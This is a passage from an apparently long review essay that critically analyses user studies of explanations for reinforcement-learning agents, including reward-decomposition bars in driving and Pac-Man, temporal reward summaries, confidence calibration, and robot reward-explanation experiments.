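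The gain from the combination could come from the video, the extra reward bars, or both. According to the description of the displays, people who saw only bars saw them for the chosen action, while people who saw the combination also saw them for the alternative. They could therefore compare the two actions component by component, as in a reward difference explanation. The extra bars may have helped as much as the video did, or more. Neither study included a group with two sets of bars and no video, which would have separated these effects.

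Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, but practice is unlikely to explain its high score, because people in the first study who saw only the combination scored almost the same.

The choice of moments also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers chose moments at random from the cars' driving. When the moments were informative, all three explanations helped, with no significant difference between them. When the moments were less informative, the researchers describe everything except the combination as less useful than a coin toss. Someone who looks at a chart for an arbitrary moment may therefore learn much less than the main results suggest.

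The combination helped most with the car the researchers call Agent 1. They explain that this car's first preference, changing lanes, is hard to separate from its second, being in the right-hand lane. This makes sense, because a car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand one. But in their list of rewards, Agent 1 gets 8 points for the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes, the opposite order. The description fits Agent 3, so it is unclear which car was the difficult one.

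Participants did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of 49 (53%) ranked the combination last, and 28 (57%) ranked the alternative videos first. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". In the first study, average satisfaction was highest for the summary videos, at 5.4 out of 7, although the people who saw them scored no better than chance. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, so they do not show that people preferred the least useful display, and a designer could not use them to identify the most useful one.

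### A comparison with altered game images

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compares reward bars with saliency maps and with its own method, which changes a Pac-Man image slightly so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, if the agent takes a detour but would go straight to a pill if the ghost were removed, a viewer can infer that it is avoiding the ghost. The paper reports that participants earned 50% of the maximum score with these altered images, compared with 60% with reward bars in Septon and colleagues' work and 37% with saliency maps in a 2021 study.

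These percentages come from different tasks. Huber and colleagues asked participants to choose up to two of six objects that mattered most to an agent's strategy, rather than asking about pairs of rewards. Participants earned a point only if they chose the correct object and no wrong one, though they could also choose Pac-Man without losing the point. There are 21 ways to choose one or two of six objects, and two of them earn the point, so choosing among them at random succeeds about 10% of the time instead of 33%.

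The score for altered images also appears to be slightly too low. Participants averaged 1.65 points across three agents, which is 55% of the maximum. A simple correction for guessing gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that a group achieved:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

For reward bars, this is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.40. For altered images, it is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.50, or about 0.45 with the lower score of 50%. Altered images therefore score higher than reward bars after the adjustment, although their raw score is lower. This is weak evidence about which explanation works best, because people do not guess evenly and the agents were different. One of Huber's agents earned points only for power pills, and another only for staying alive, which may have made their strategies easier to recognise.

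Septon and colleagues make a similar comparison with the saliency-map study and conclude that it supports using explanations built into an agent over ones added after training. But the saliency maps appeared on video and the bars on still images, and the researchers suggest this may explain part of the difference.

To test whether people could use what they had learned, Huber and colleagues also asked participants which of two agents should play for them if the aim was a high score, and which if the aim was long survival. The altered images had helped people identify the agents' strategies but did not improve these choices. The agent trained to stay alive survived about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent survived 708 steps and scored 2,036. People often assume that an agent that lives longer will score more. Knowing an agent's priorities was not enough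 to predict its results. The two series of experiments on reward bars did not test whether people could make this kind of choice.

### The size of a reward and how often it comes

A person can read reward bars correctly and still give the wrong ranking of an agent's rewards. Suppose component $c$ pays $w_c$ points each time its event occurs. Its component value is then

$$Q_c(s,a)=w_c\,N_c(s,a),\qquad N_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{event } c \text{ at step } t\}\right]$$

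where $N_c$ is the discounted number of times the agent expects the event. A tall bar can mean a large reward that comes rarely or a small one that comes often.

The Good Citizen car earns 8 points per step in the right-hand lane, 3 per lane change and, for simplicity, 1 per step at high speed. In this example, it is driving fast in the right-hand lane of an empty road, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward earned at every step is worth 10 times its one-step value in total. If the car left the lane and came back, it would earn 6 points for two lane changes but miss 8 for one step outside the lane, so the best policy is to stay.

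| | Right-hand lane | Changing lanes | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points each time | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected number of times, discounted | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accurate bar for staying | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Accurate bar for moving left, then returning | 72 | 5.7 | 10 |

Anyone who looks at the bars for staying will rank speed above lane changes. This ranking correctly describes the car's expected rewards. But if the answer key follows the points, it puts lane changes second, and the person loses a mark. Someone who watches a video of this car would make the same mistake, because the car never changes lanes.

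Bars for a second action help here. By moving left, the car would lose 8 points in the right-hand lane component and gain 5.7 for changing lanes, while its speed would be the same either way. Readers can therefore see that lane changes matter to this choice and speed does not. This may be one reason why Amitai and colleagues' participants did so much better when they had bars for two actions. Readers still can't tell what the reward for one lane change is, because the 5.7 is 3 points multiplied by 1.9 discounted lane changes. A chart could show both numbers, for instance by labelling the bar "1.9 lane changes at 3 points each".

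The blue-ghost agent in Pac-Man shows how much component values can differ from an agent's priorities. Its weights were 10 for ghosts and 0.1 for normal pills, so a ghost was worth at least 200 points to it and a normal pill 0.1, unless training rescaled the rewards. Yet the component values for ghosts and normal pills were nearly equal, which would require the agent to expect about 2,000 pills for every ghost. Readers could see from the chart that both rewards contributed about equally to the total, but not that the agent would give up thousands of pills to catch one ghost.

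### An answer key drawn partly from the bars

The researchers could take the correct answers about the cars' priorities from the list of rewards. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues instead judged each trained agent's priorities from its component values and actions.

The choice is defensible, since an agent's priorities can reasonably mean what it pursues. But it makes the experiment partly circular, because the bars display component values, which also helped determine the correct answers. People with bars therefore saw some of the evidence used to set those answers, while people with videos saw only the behaviour. This may explain part of the bars' advantage in Pac-Man.

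The survey's instructions made the problem worse. They told participants that agents "might give different weights to the different components" and might therefore care more about one kind of pill than another. Someone who took "care" to refer to these weights would often disagree with the answer key:

| Agent | Answer key | Ranking by weight | Ranking by weighted points per item |
|---|---|---|---|
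| Normal-pill agent | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts | All equal | Ghosts, power pills, normal pills |
| Power-pill agent | Power pills, then normal pills and ghosts equally | Power pills, then normal pills and ghosts equally | Power pills, ghosts, normal pills |
| Blue-ghost agent | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills | Ghosts, then normal pills and power pills equally | Ghosts, power pills, normal pills |
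| Pairs that match the key | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

A participant who knew every weight exactly would score only 56% if the survey covered all nine pairs. One who knew how many points each item was worth to each agent would score 44%, the same as picking one of the two rewards at random. A low score in Pac-Man can therefore mean that a participant answered a different but equally sensible question.

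The driving experiments are better evidence because their answers did not have to come from the component values. Bars improved scores there too, though by less than in Pac-Man. This gap would be expected if the Pac-Man answer key had favoured the bars, but the games also differed in the number of bars and in how much the agents' behaviour varied.

Even without this problem, the task suits reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants have to say which of two labelled components matters more, and the chart shows this almost directly, with a bar for each. One person explained their answer by saying that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". The result shows that many people without technical training can find the taller bar and connect it to a priority. It gives little reason to expect that they could also predict the agent's actions, and bars did not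 consistently help the Oregon students do that.

### Were these bars faithful?

Septon and colleagues chose reward bars partly because they consider them more trustworthy than saliency maps. They write that reward decomposition has the advantage of "faithfully representing the underlying decision model". Both series of experiments used agents trained with HRA, which learns each component's values as if the agent would pursue only that component.

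The claim is correct about the computation, because the trained agents chose actions by the total of the displayed values. In the driving task, Septon and colleagues' participants could see the values for all five actions and, in principle, repeat the calculation. The Pac-Man chart also showed values the agent used, but only for the chosen action, so nobody could tell from it why the agent chose that action over the others.

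Neither team reports comparing the reward bars with the rewards the agents went on to collect, so the claim is unsupported for outcomes. Juozapaitis and colleagues, whom both teams cite for the idea of using reward bars as explanations, had warned that HRA's bars can mislead. Septon and colleagues found that a car trained with separate components performed as well as an ordinary one (average rewards of 39 and 38), which shows that the method did not harm the driving but doesn't test whether the bars are accurate.

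This fault could have raised participants' scores. On the empty road, HRA's lane-change component is computed as if the Good Citizen will change lanes at every opportunity after the current step, so its bar for staying would be 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 0. The bars for the right-hand lane and speed would remain at 80 and 10, and the car would still stay in its lane. Someone reading this chart would rank the right-hand lane first, lane changes second and speed third, as the list of rewards does. The ranking would be correct because the chart included reward from lane changes that the car would never make.

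The effect depends on the setting. When every reward is available at every step, HRA's bars come close to the size of each reward multiplied by the same number, so their order matches the order of the rewards. In traffic, or in a maze with many pills and few ghosts, availability would still distort the order. The real cars drove among other vehicles, so the example shows that the effect could have influenced the scores, but not by how much. Because of this possible influence, participants' success at ranking rewards is not evidence that the bars were accurate about outcomes. Retraining the same cars with drQ could make the charts better forecasts but lower participants' scores.

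## Identifying an agent's goal, and whether confidence tracks accuracy

In the priority-ranking experiments, people were given the names of the rewards and only had to say which mattered more. Towers and colleagues set a harder task in October 2025. They gave 100 people an explanation of a single decision and asked which of four goals the agent was pursuing. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know when debugging.

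None of the explanations tested used reward bars. The closest one summarized future reward split by time instead of by type, and most people did little better with it than by guessing. Many were also confident in wrong answers.

### Four agents and four explanations

All four agents played Ms. Pac-Man. One earned 1 point for each dot it ate, and another earned 1 point for each energy pill or ghost. A third earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The researchers included it because engineers also need to recognise behaviour that looks irrational.

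Each participant answered four questions with each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar episodes | A video of the agent after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward summary | A description and chart of the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A written description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
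| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 |
| Random guessing | – | 25% | About 5 |

With 400 answers per explanation, guessers would usually score between 21% and 29%. Participants scored above that range with the videos and the reward summary, but not with the other two explanations.

The researchers took 20 game positions, five from each agent's play, and paired every position with all four agents, so participants could not work out the goal from the position alone. But in three-quarters of the questions, the agent was in a position from another agent's game, where its estimates may have been less reliable. For instance, an agent that tries to die would rarely see a half-empty maze.

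The videos worked for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. This is not very surprising, since the videos showed the agent pursuing its goal. No group watched ordinary videos of the same agents, so it is unclear whether choosing similar episodes helped.

In the priority-ranking experiments, by contrast, people learned more from reward bars than from videos. Those bars had labels such as "speed" or "ghosts", while the reward summary showed unlabeled amounts. The tasks also differed, but the missing labels are a likely reason for the reversal.

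With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to die, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was eating dots. The networks evidently did not look at what people expected an agent with each goal to look at.

The next-action descriptions appeared to work for only one agent, the one that tried to survive, whose goal people identified 46.5% of the time. But people also chose "survive" for about a third of the questions about the other agents, so much of that score reflects a preference for that answer.

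### Splitting reward by time

The reward summary is based on temporal reward decomposition, which Towers and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each action, their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for everything later:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^iR_{t+i}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^iR_{t+i}\right]$$

The entries add up to the ordinary $Q$-value, for the same reason that component values do. In training, the target for the first entry is the reward the agent has just received. The targets for the later entries are the network's predictions for the next state, discounted and shifted to the following entry. As in drQ, these predictions are all for the next action with the highest total, so the entries describe a single policy.

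The researchers' example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to collect a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, its values can be split in two ways:

| Path | Total | Split by time (steps 0 to 4) | Split by type (coins, treasure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 3.52 | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 3.52, 0 |
| Up | 3.26 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 0, 3.26 |

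The split by time shows why the drone prefers the coins. Both paths are worth 4 points before discounting, but the coins start arriving sooner. The split by type shows that one path leads to coins and the other to treasure, but not why the drone values 4 points of coins more than 4 points of treasure.

When the researchers compared firing immediately with waiting in the submarine game Seaquest, the chart had one positive spike and one negative spike, and then the expected rewards converged. The agent apparently predicted the same hit either way, only slightly later if it waited. Reward bars would almost entirely hide this difference, because they add up all the steps and the two spikes would nearly cancel.

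A chart could split reward by both time and component, as the step-by-step predictions for the taxi did, and Towers and colleagues suggest this as future work. The summary in their survey split reward by time alone, so the survey's results apply to reward bars only by analogy.

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes the original charts as explanations for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning. For everyone else, a language model summarises the predicted rewards in words. Survey participants saw both the chart and a summary of this kind.

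### What the minus sign gave away

One goal raised the reward summary's average score. People recognised the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three agents. Towers and colleagues attribute the difference to the minus sign, which appeared only in that agent's rewards.

A simple model shows how much of the score this clue could explain. Suppose a share $f$ of people noticed the clue and everyone otherwise guessed. Those who noticed it would always recognise the agent that was trying to die, and would guess among three goals for the others. The observed 50.5% then gives

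$$f+\frac{1-f}{4}=0.505,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=0.34$$

The expected accuracy on the other three goals is

$$\frac{f}{3}+\frac{1-f}{4}\approx0.278$$

This makes the predicted overall score 33.5%; the actual score was 34.9%. The minus sign could therefore account for nearly all of the summary's advantage over guessing, even if only a third of participants used it.

Individual scores fit this account. With the reward summary, 87 people got at least one question right, compared with about 68 expected from guessing. But only nine got three or more right, not many more than the five expected. A clue that helps with one goal would produce this pattern.

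The amounts were much more informative than the sign. The surviving agent should expect close to half a point at every step, while dots bring separate rewards of 1 point, and pills and ghosts bring rewards less often. Someone who knew the four reward functions could often have told these patterns apart, but most participants apparently could not connect them to a goal.

If the survey had used labelled reward bars, a single bar marked "dots" would have revealed the answer. This suggests that participants in the priority-ranking experiments relied heavily on the labels, and that people without technical training learn little from the size and timing of a reward when they don't know what it is for. Whether a bar is positive or negative would also be a poor guide to goals in ordinary reward bars, because sensible agents have penalties too.

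### Confident answers that were wrong

After each question, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Combining the two highest and the two lowest ratings gives these results:

| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when neutral | Accuracy when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar episodes | 68% | 57% | 49% | 38% |
| Reward summary | 45% | 37% | 33% | 35% |
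| Next action | 55% | 28% | 29% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 25% | 18% |

Across all four explanations, people were confident in 54% of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. About a third of all answers were therefore confident and wrong.

For the videos, accuracy rose from 38% to 57% as confidence increased. For the reward summary, accuracy barely changed with confidence. For the next-action descriptions, accuracy was between 28% and 30% at the three middle confidence ratings, which does not quite support the claim by Towers and colleagues that it fell with each step up in confidence. The apparent decline comes from the lowest and highest ratings, and the lowest had only nine answers.

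The lack of a relationship between confidence and accuracy is partly unavoidable, because if people are guessing, their confidence can't predict which answers are right. It is more worrying that people were confident in more than half of their answers about next-action descriptions, even though those answers were hardly better than guesses.

Participants also rated each explanation as a whole, and Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how easy people thought the task was or how well they felt they understood the explanation. Average ratings of understanding were 3.56 out of 5 for the videos, 3.50 for the next-action descriptions, 3.23 for the saliency maps and 3.01 for the reward summary. A developer who relied on these ratings would correctly choose the videos, but would rank the next-action descriptions almost as high, even though accuracy with them was 24 percentage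 points lower. The developer would also rank the reward summary last, even though it led to the second-highest accuracy.

Towers's thesis states that people preferred the temporal explanations in both of its surveys, but in the goal-identification survey this was true only of the videos. The reward summary received the lowest average ratings for confidence, ease and understanding.

Some of the low scores may reflect how people took the survey. Participants who spent longer on the questions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak and write that slower participants were not significantly more accurate. But if time and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation this large would occur in only about one in a thousand surveys of 100 people, though it accounts for only a tenth of the variation in scores. Several participants wrote that the survey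 or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would improve the descriptions if they ran it again.

### When ratings are informative

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether less correct explanations lead to worse understanding and whether people notice. Its 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted part of each curve. Depending on the participant's group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the stretch that determined the class.

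Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more. Guessing would score 50%. The four groups averaged 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, from the most correct explanations to the least. Inaccurate explanations clearly made people's predictions worse, although the difference between the first two groups was inconclusive. But 40% of people whose explanations were 70% correct, and 37% of those whose explanations were 55% correct, still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations.

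Ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Guessing could explain the weak correlations in the two groups with the least correct explanations, but some people in the 85% group predicted well, and that group's ratings were still mostly uninformative. With about 50 people per group, these correlations are imprecise. If the pattern is real, readers would have to know that an explanation was correct before they could trust their sense of understanding it.

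Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the AI's rule. Of the 23 who saw fully correct explanations and predicted at least 80% of decisions, only 12 described the rule correctly. In the Oregon experiment, people who saw reward bars gave better descriptions but did not consistently make better predictions. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other.

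People's ratings of explanations sometimes agree with their task scores. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to identify what was causing an agent's problem. Those with explanations succeeded 65% of the time and those without 27%, and the satisfaction ratings also favoured the explanations.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. This effect may depend on a person's experience with AI. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites research in which AI novices gained less than experts from explanations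 but were more prone to "illusory satisfaction".

### Preferring the less useful explanation

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known warning about ratings. Its simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage, and explained its answer either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

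In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people used the AI's advice and explanations to make their own judgements. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred it when predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
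| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share who preferred it when judging | 37% | 63% |

People's preferences reversed when they made their own judgements. Most then preferred the ingredient list, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. The prediction scores did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

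They suggest that people have to study an explanation to make a prediction, but can skip it when they have their own decision to make. Identifying a goal also requires studying the explanation, so the survey's 53.0% for videos may overstate how much an engineer would learn while busy with other work, although debugging does require attention to the agent.

Participants in this study rated the AI as more helpful when it explained its advice, and their accuracy was also higher, at 74% compared with 68% for those who saw the advice alone. Ratings and accuracy also agreed in the study with world models. Ratings may be a better guide to whether an explanation is more useful than none than to which of two explanations is better. Even the first use is unreliable, since participants in the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations.

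### Conclusions the explanation does not support

People can also read a chart correctly and then infer something it doesn't show. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people and four kinds of explanation for simple models that predicted health risks. The explanations described the models exactly, so the errors could not have come from inaccurate explanations.

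For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". With a bar chart of how important each health measurement was to the model, 68% correctly judged the statement that the chart settled. For the statements left open, the highest share of correct answers with any of the four kinds of explanation was 39%, only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing.

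People who correctly judged the statement that the bar chart gave enough information to settle were more confident than people who got it wrong. But when the chart didn't give enough information, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't. This was also true when people saw the model itself, but the difference was not significant for the other two explanations.

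*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a later experiment with 316 people, used charts that look much more like reward bars. Positive and negative bars showed how much each fact about a person contributed to a credit score. People who saw only the chart and a short note correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the chart. When the answer was not in the chart, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time.

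A typical mistake in the researchers' earlier interviews was to assume that if a low value had lowered the score, raising that value would raise it. The chart showed only how much the current value contributed, not how a different value would change the score.

Readers can easily make similar mistakes with reward bars, such as reading the height of the ghost bar as the number of points one ghost is worth. No published study of reward bars appears to have tested whether readers recognise questions that can't be answered from the chart.

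Adding explanations may not help. In the interviews, nine people saw three kinds of explanation side by side, which together contained the answer to every question. Many kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. Some thought another explanation's apparent agreement confirmed their mistaken interpretation, and others ignored explanations that conflicted with theirs.

Direct correction worked better. One group used a chatbot that told them when the chart could not answer a question, and why. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions. Another group's chatbot also gave a different explanation that did answer the question, and this group recognised 65.7%.

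These people also did better on questions the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But extra practice may explain some of the improvement, because both chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot.

Higher ratings again went with worse understanding. People whose chatbot only told them about the chart's limits understood the chart better than people who had no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed.

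## Studies of people who work with or teach a robot

Several experiments test whether people understand a robot's reward function by having them use it, for instance to plan a route that scores well or to correct what the robot has learned. In most of them, people are told about the reward function itself rather than the amounts the robot expects from one action, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward bars. But they test whether people can act on an explanation, which the experiments on reward bars did not.

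### Telling people the reward function

Researchers who study human-robot collaboration usually write the reward for a state as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

A feature $\phi_i$ is something measurable, such as the distance to a laptop, and its weight $w_i$ is the number of points each unit adds or subtracts. A robot can estimate the weights from a person's demonstrations but may get some wrong. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah reason that people will teach a robot faster if they can see where its reward function is wrong.

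Their paper is a plan for an experiment that would compare six types of explanation. It separates explanations that describe features and weights from those that describe the resulting behaviour. One of the six types is factored Q-values, another name for component values.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the experiment. Reward functions with more features increased participants' workload and worsened their understanding. Stating the reward function directly worked well whether it had few features or many. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features under one heading. For example, a passenger might be told that a car puts safety ahead of speed, rather than being given a dozen separate weights. When the reward had many features, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings,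 while complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload.

If the comparison included component values, as planned, they supported understanding less well than direct statements or abstractions did. That would make sense, because the tests measured knowledge of the reward function, and a component value combines a weight with how often the agent expects the event, so people would have had to infer the weights. A list of weights, however, can't show why a robot chose one corridor over another on a particular trip.

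Two of the tests that Sanneman and Shah developed measure quite different things. In the feature ranking test, people put features in order of importance. The score is the overlap between the pairwise comparisons in the person's ranking, $W_H$, and the correct ones, $W_{GT}$:

$$FR=\frac{|W_H\cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H\cup W_{GT}|}$$

If the correct order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, two of their three comparisons are right. The two orders together contain four different comparisons, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

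In the best demonstration test, people carry out the task as well as they can:

$$BD=1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^-)}$$

Here $\xi^*$ is the best possible route, $\xi_H$ the person's route and $\xi^-$ the worst one. If these earn 6, 4 and −2 points, the score is 0.75.

Someone who has just heard the weights can pass the ranking test from memory, but the demonstration test is harder because it requires turning the weights into a plan. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed how scores on four such tests vary together and found two components, one for the features and weights and one for the behaviour that follows from them. This fits the gap between descriptions and predictions in the Oregon experiment.

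Lee, Admoni and Simmons went further by giving people the features but not the weights in an online study, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Participants inferred the weights by watching a robot in three different tasks. For each task, they then predicted the robot's whole route in six new settings, two easy, two medium and two hard. The priority-ranking experiments on reward bars tested only the equivalent of inferring the weights.

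### How much to simplify

Abstractions are easier to take in than complete information, but they leave things out. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a method from information theory to choose what to leave out. The information bottleneck sorts inputs $X$ into groups $Z$ so as to maximise

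$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

The first term is the number of bits the groups give about the reward $Y$. The second is the number of bits they give about the inputs, which the researchers call complexity. A larger $\beta$ favours fewer, broader groups. The researchers measure what a grouping loses by its distortion, which is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction of each reward from its group alone.

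Suppose a map has four squares with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. These are four ways to group them:

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |
| {0.8, 0.6} and {−0.2, −0.4} | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| {0.8, −0.2} and {0.6, −0.4} | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.26 |

The second grouping has half the detail but is almost as useful. The third is just as simple but nearly useless, because it groups good squares with bad ones.

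Sanneman and colleagues tested such groupings in two online experiments, each with 45 people after exclusions. In the first, people planned a route across a grid of 25 squares with rewards between −1 and 1. In one version the rewards fell smoothly with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. People saw a heat map of one to eight regions instead of the exact rewards. Some maps grouped squares by reward, and others grouped them by row or column, so the researchers could change distortion without changing complexity.

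In the second experiment, the reward for each colour depended on how much blue it contained. In one version the reward rose continuously with the amount of blue, and in the other it changed in steps. People saw a heat map of the colours and then planned a route across a separate grid to collect coloured samples. Participants in both experiments filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each task.

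| Correlation | Smooth grid | Random grid | Colours, continuous | Colours, stepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking with distortion | −0.97 | −0.83 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Best demonstration with distortion | −0.63 | −0.68 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Workload with complexity | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

After combining the two versions of each experiment and allowing for differences between people, the researchers found a significant link between complexity and workload in both experiments. On the grids, the fitted workload was about 80 for a map with a single region and rose by 33.5 for each extra bit of complexity. Doubling the number of equal regions adds one bit. The colour task started higher, at 156, and rose by 39.4 per bit.

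Lower distortion clearly led to better routes on the grids. The fitted demonstration score was about 1, the maximum, for a map with no distortion and 0.58 for one with a distortion of 0.2. This is good evidence that people can use a simplified picture of rewards to act well. It is weaker evidence about which explanations people find easy to understand, because a map with high distortion lacks the information needed to find the best route, so even someone who understood it perfectly would do worse.

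The ranking scores are hard to interpret except as a trend. Under the formula, a perfect ranking scores 1, and getting half the pairs right, as a guesser would on average, scores a third. The fitted score for a map with no distortion was only 0.35, but people who planned nearly perfect routes were surely not guessing which squares were better, so the researchers probably calculated the scores on a different scale.

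In the colour experiment, distortion had no clear effect on the routes. Sanneman and colleagues note that some people found the best route by luck even with an uninformative map, and they suspect that people struggled to carry information from the heat map to the separate grid. Reward bars shown beside a game require a similar step, so people might find it easier to act on the amounts if designers drew them where the action would take place.

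These maps also differ from reward bars in that they showed the reward in each region, and people added up the rewards along a route themselves. A component value is already the sum of expected future rewards, so people don't have to add them up, but they also can't see the route. Success with a map is therefore evidence that people can plan from rewards, but not that they can interpret the total of a plan someone else has made.

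### A robot arm that asks about one feature

People can also use explanations to teach a robot. If a person understands what the robot has failed to learn, their next lesson should help the robot learn it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this with a robot arm that learns to carry a mug across a table.

People teach the robot by guiding its arm. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the mug is always upright but passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 60 centimetres. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps they do care but were concentrating on the mug. To represent this ambiguity, the researchers give each feature a number $\beta_i$ for how much attention the person paid to it, as well as its weight $\theta_i$. The probability that the person demonstrates a movement $\tau$ is then

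$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the movement's total for feature $i$. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every possible weight for that feature fits the demonstrations equally well.

The method looks for features that vary more in the person's demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. The robot then names the feature the person was most likely not controlling and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When the robot learns from both sets, it assumes that the person paid little attention to the named feature in the first set and a lot in the second, and the reverse for the other features.

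In simulations, this method recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features did. The researchers then tested three kinds of request with a real robot arm and 12 people. The robot either asked for a demonstration without guidance, carried the mug the way its current reward function favoured before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under every kind of request, 216 in all. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Whenever the robot named a feature, it was the correct one, so the study tested how people respond to a correct prompt and did not test how well the robot identifies the neglected feature.

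To score the lessons, the researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed earlier set, trained a reward function on the combined set and selected the movements with the highest predicted reward. They then measured the change in these movements' true reward as a fraction of the range across all test movements.

| Request | Change in true reward | Workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
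| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showing a movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The reward improved only when the robot named the feature, and the difference between the requests was significant ($F(2,22)=14.94$, $p<.001$). The $F$ value implies that the kind of request accounted for about 58% of the variation left after allowing for differences between people. That is a large effect statistically, but the gain was only about 2% of the range. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly.

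Most of the advantage came from how the program weighted the demonstrations. The researchers used the attention weights only when the robot had named a feature, because only then did they have reason to assume what the person was attending to. Without the weights, demonstrations given after people heard the feature's name changed the true reward by −0.017, almost the same as with no guidance. When the researchers applied the weights to all three kinds of request, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a real difference.

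The comparison probably overstates how much the prompt itself contributed. Merker and colleagues reasonably treat the weighting as part of the benefit, since naming a feature justifies the weighting, but this argument applies fully only to the new demonstrations. The method detects the neglected feature from the first set of demonstrations alone, so the program could reduce that feature's influence in the first set whatever the robot asked next.

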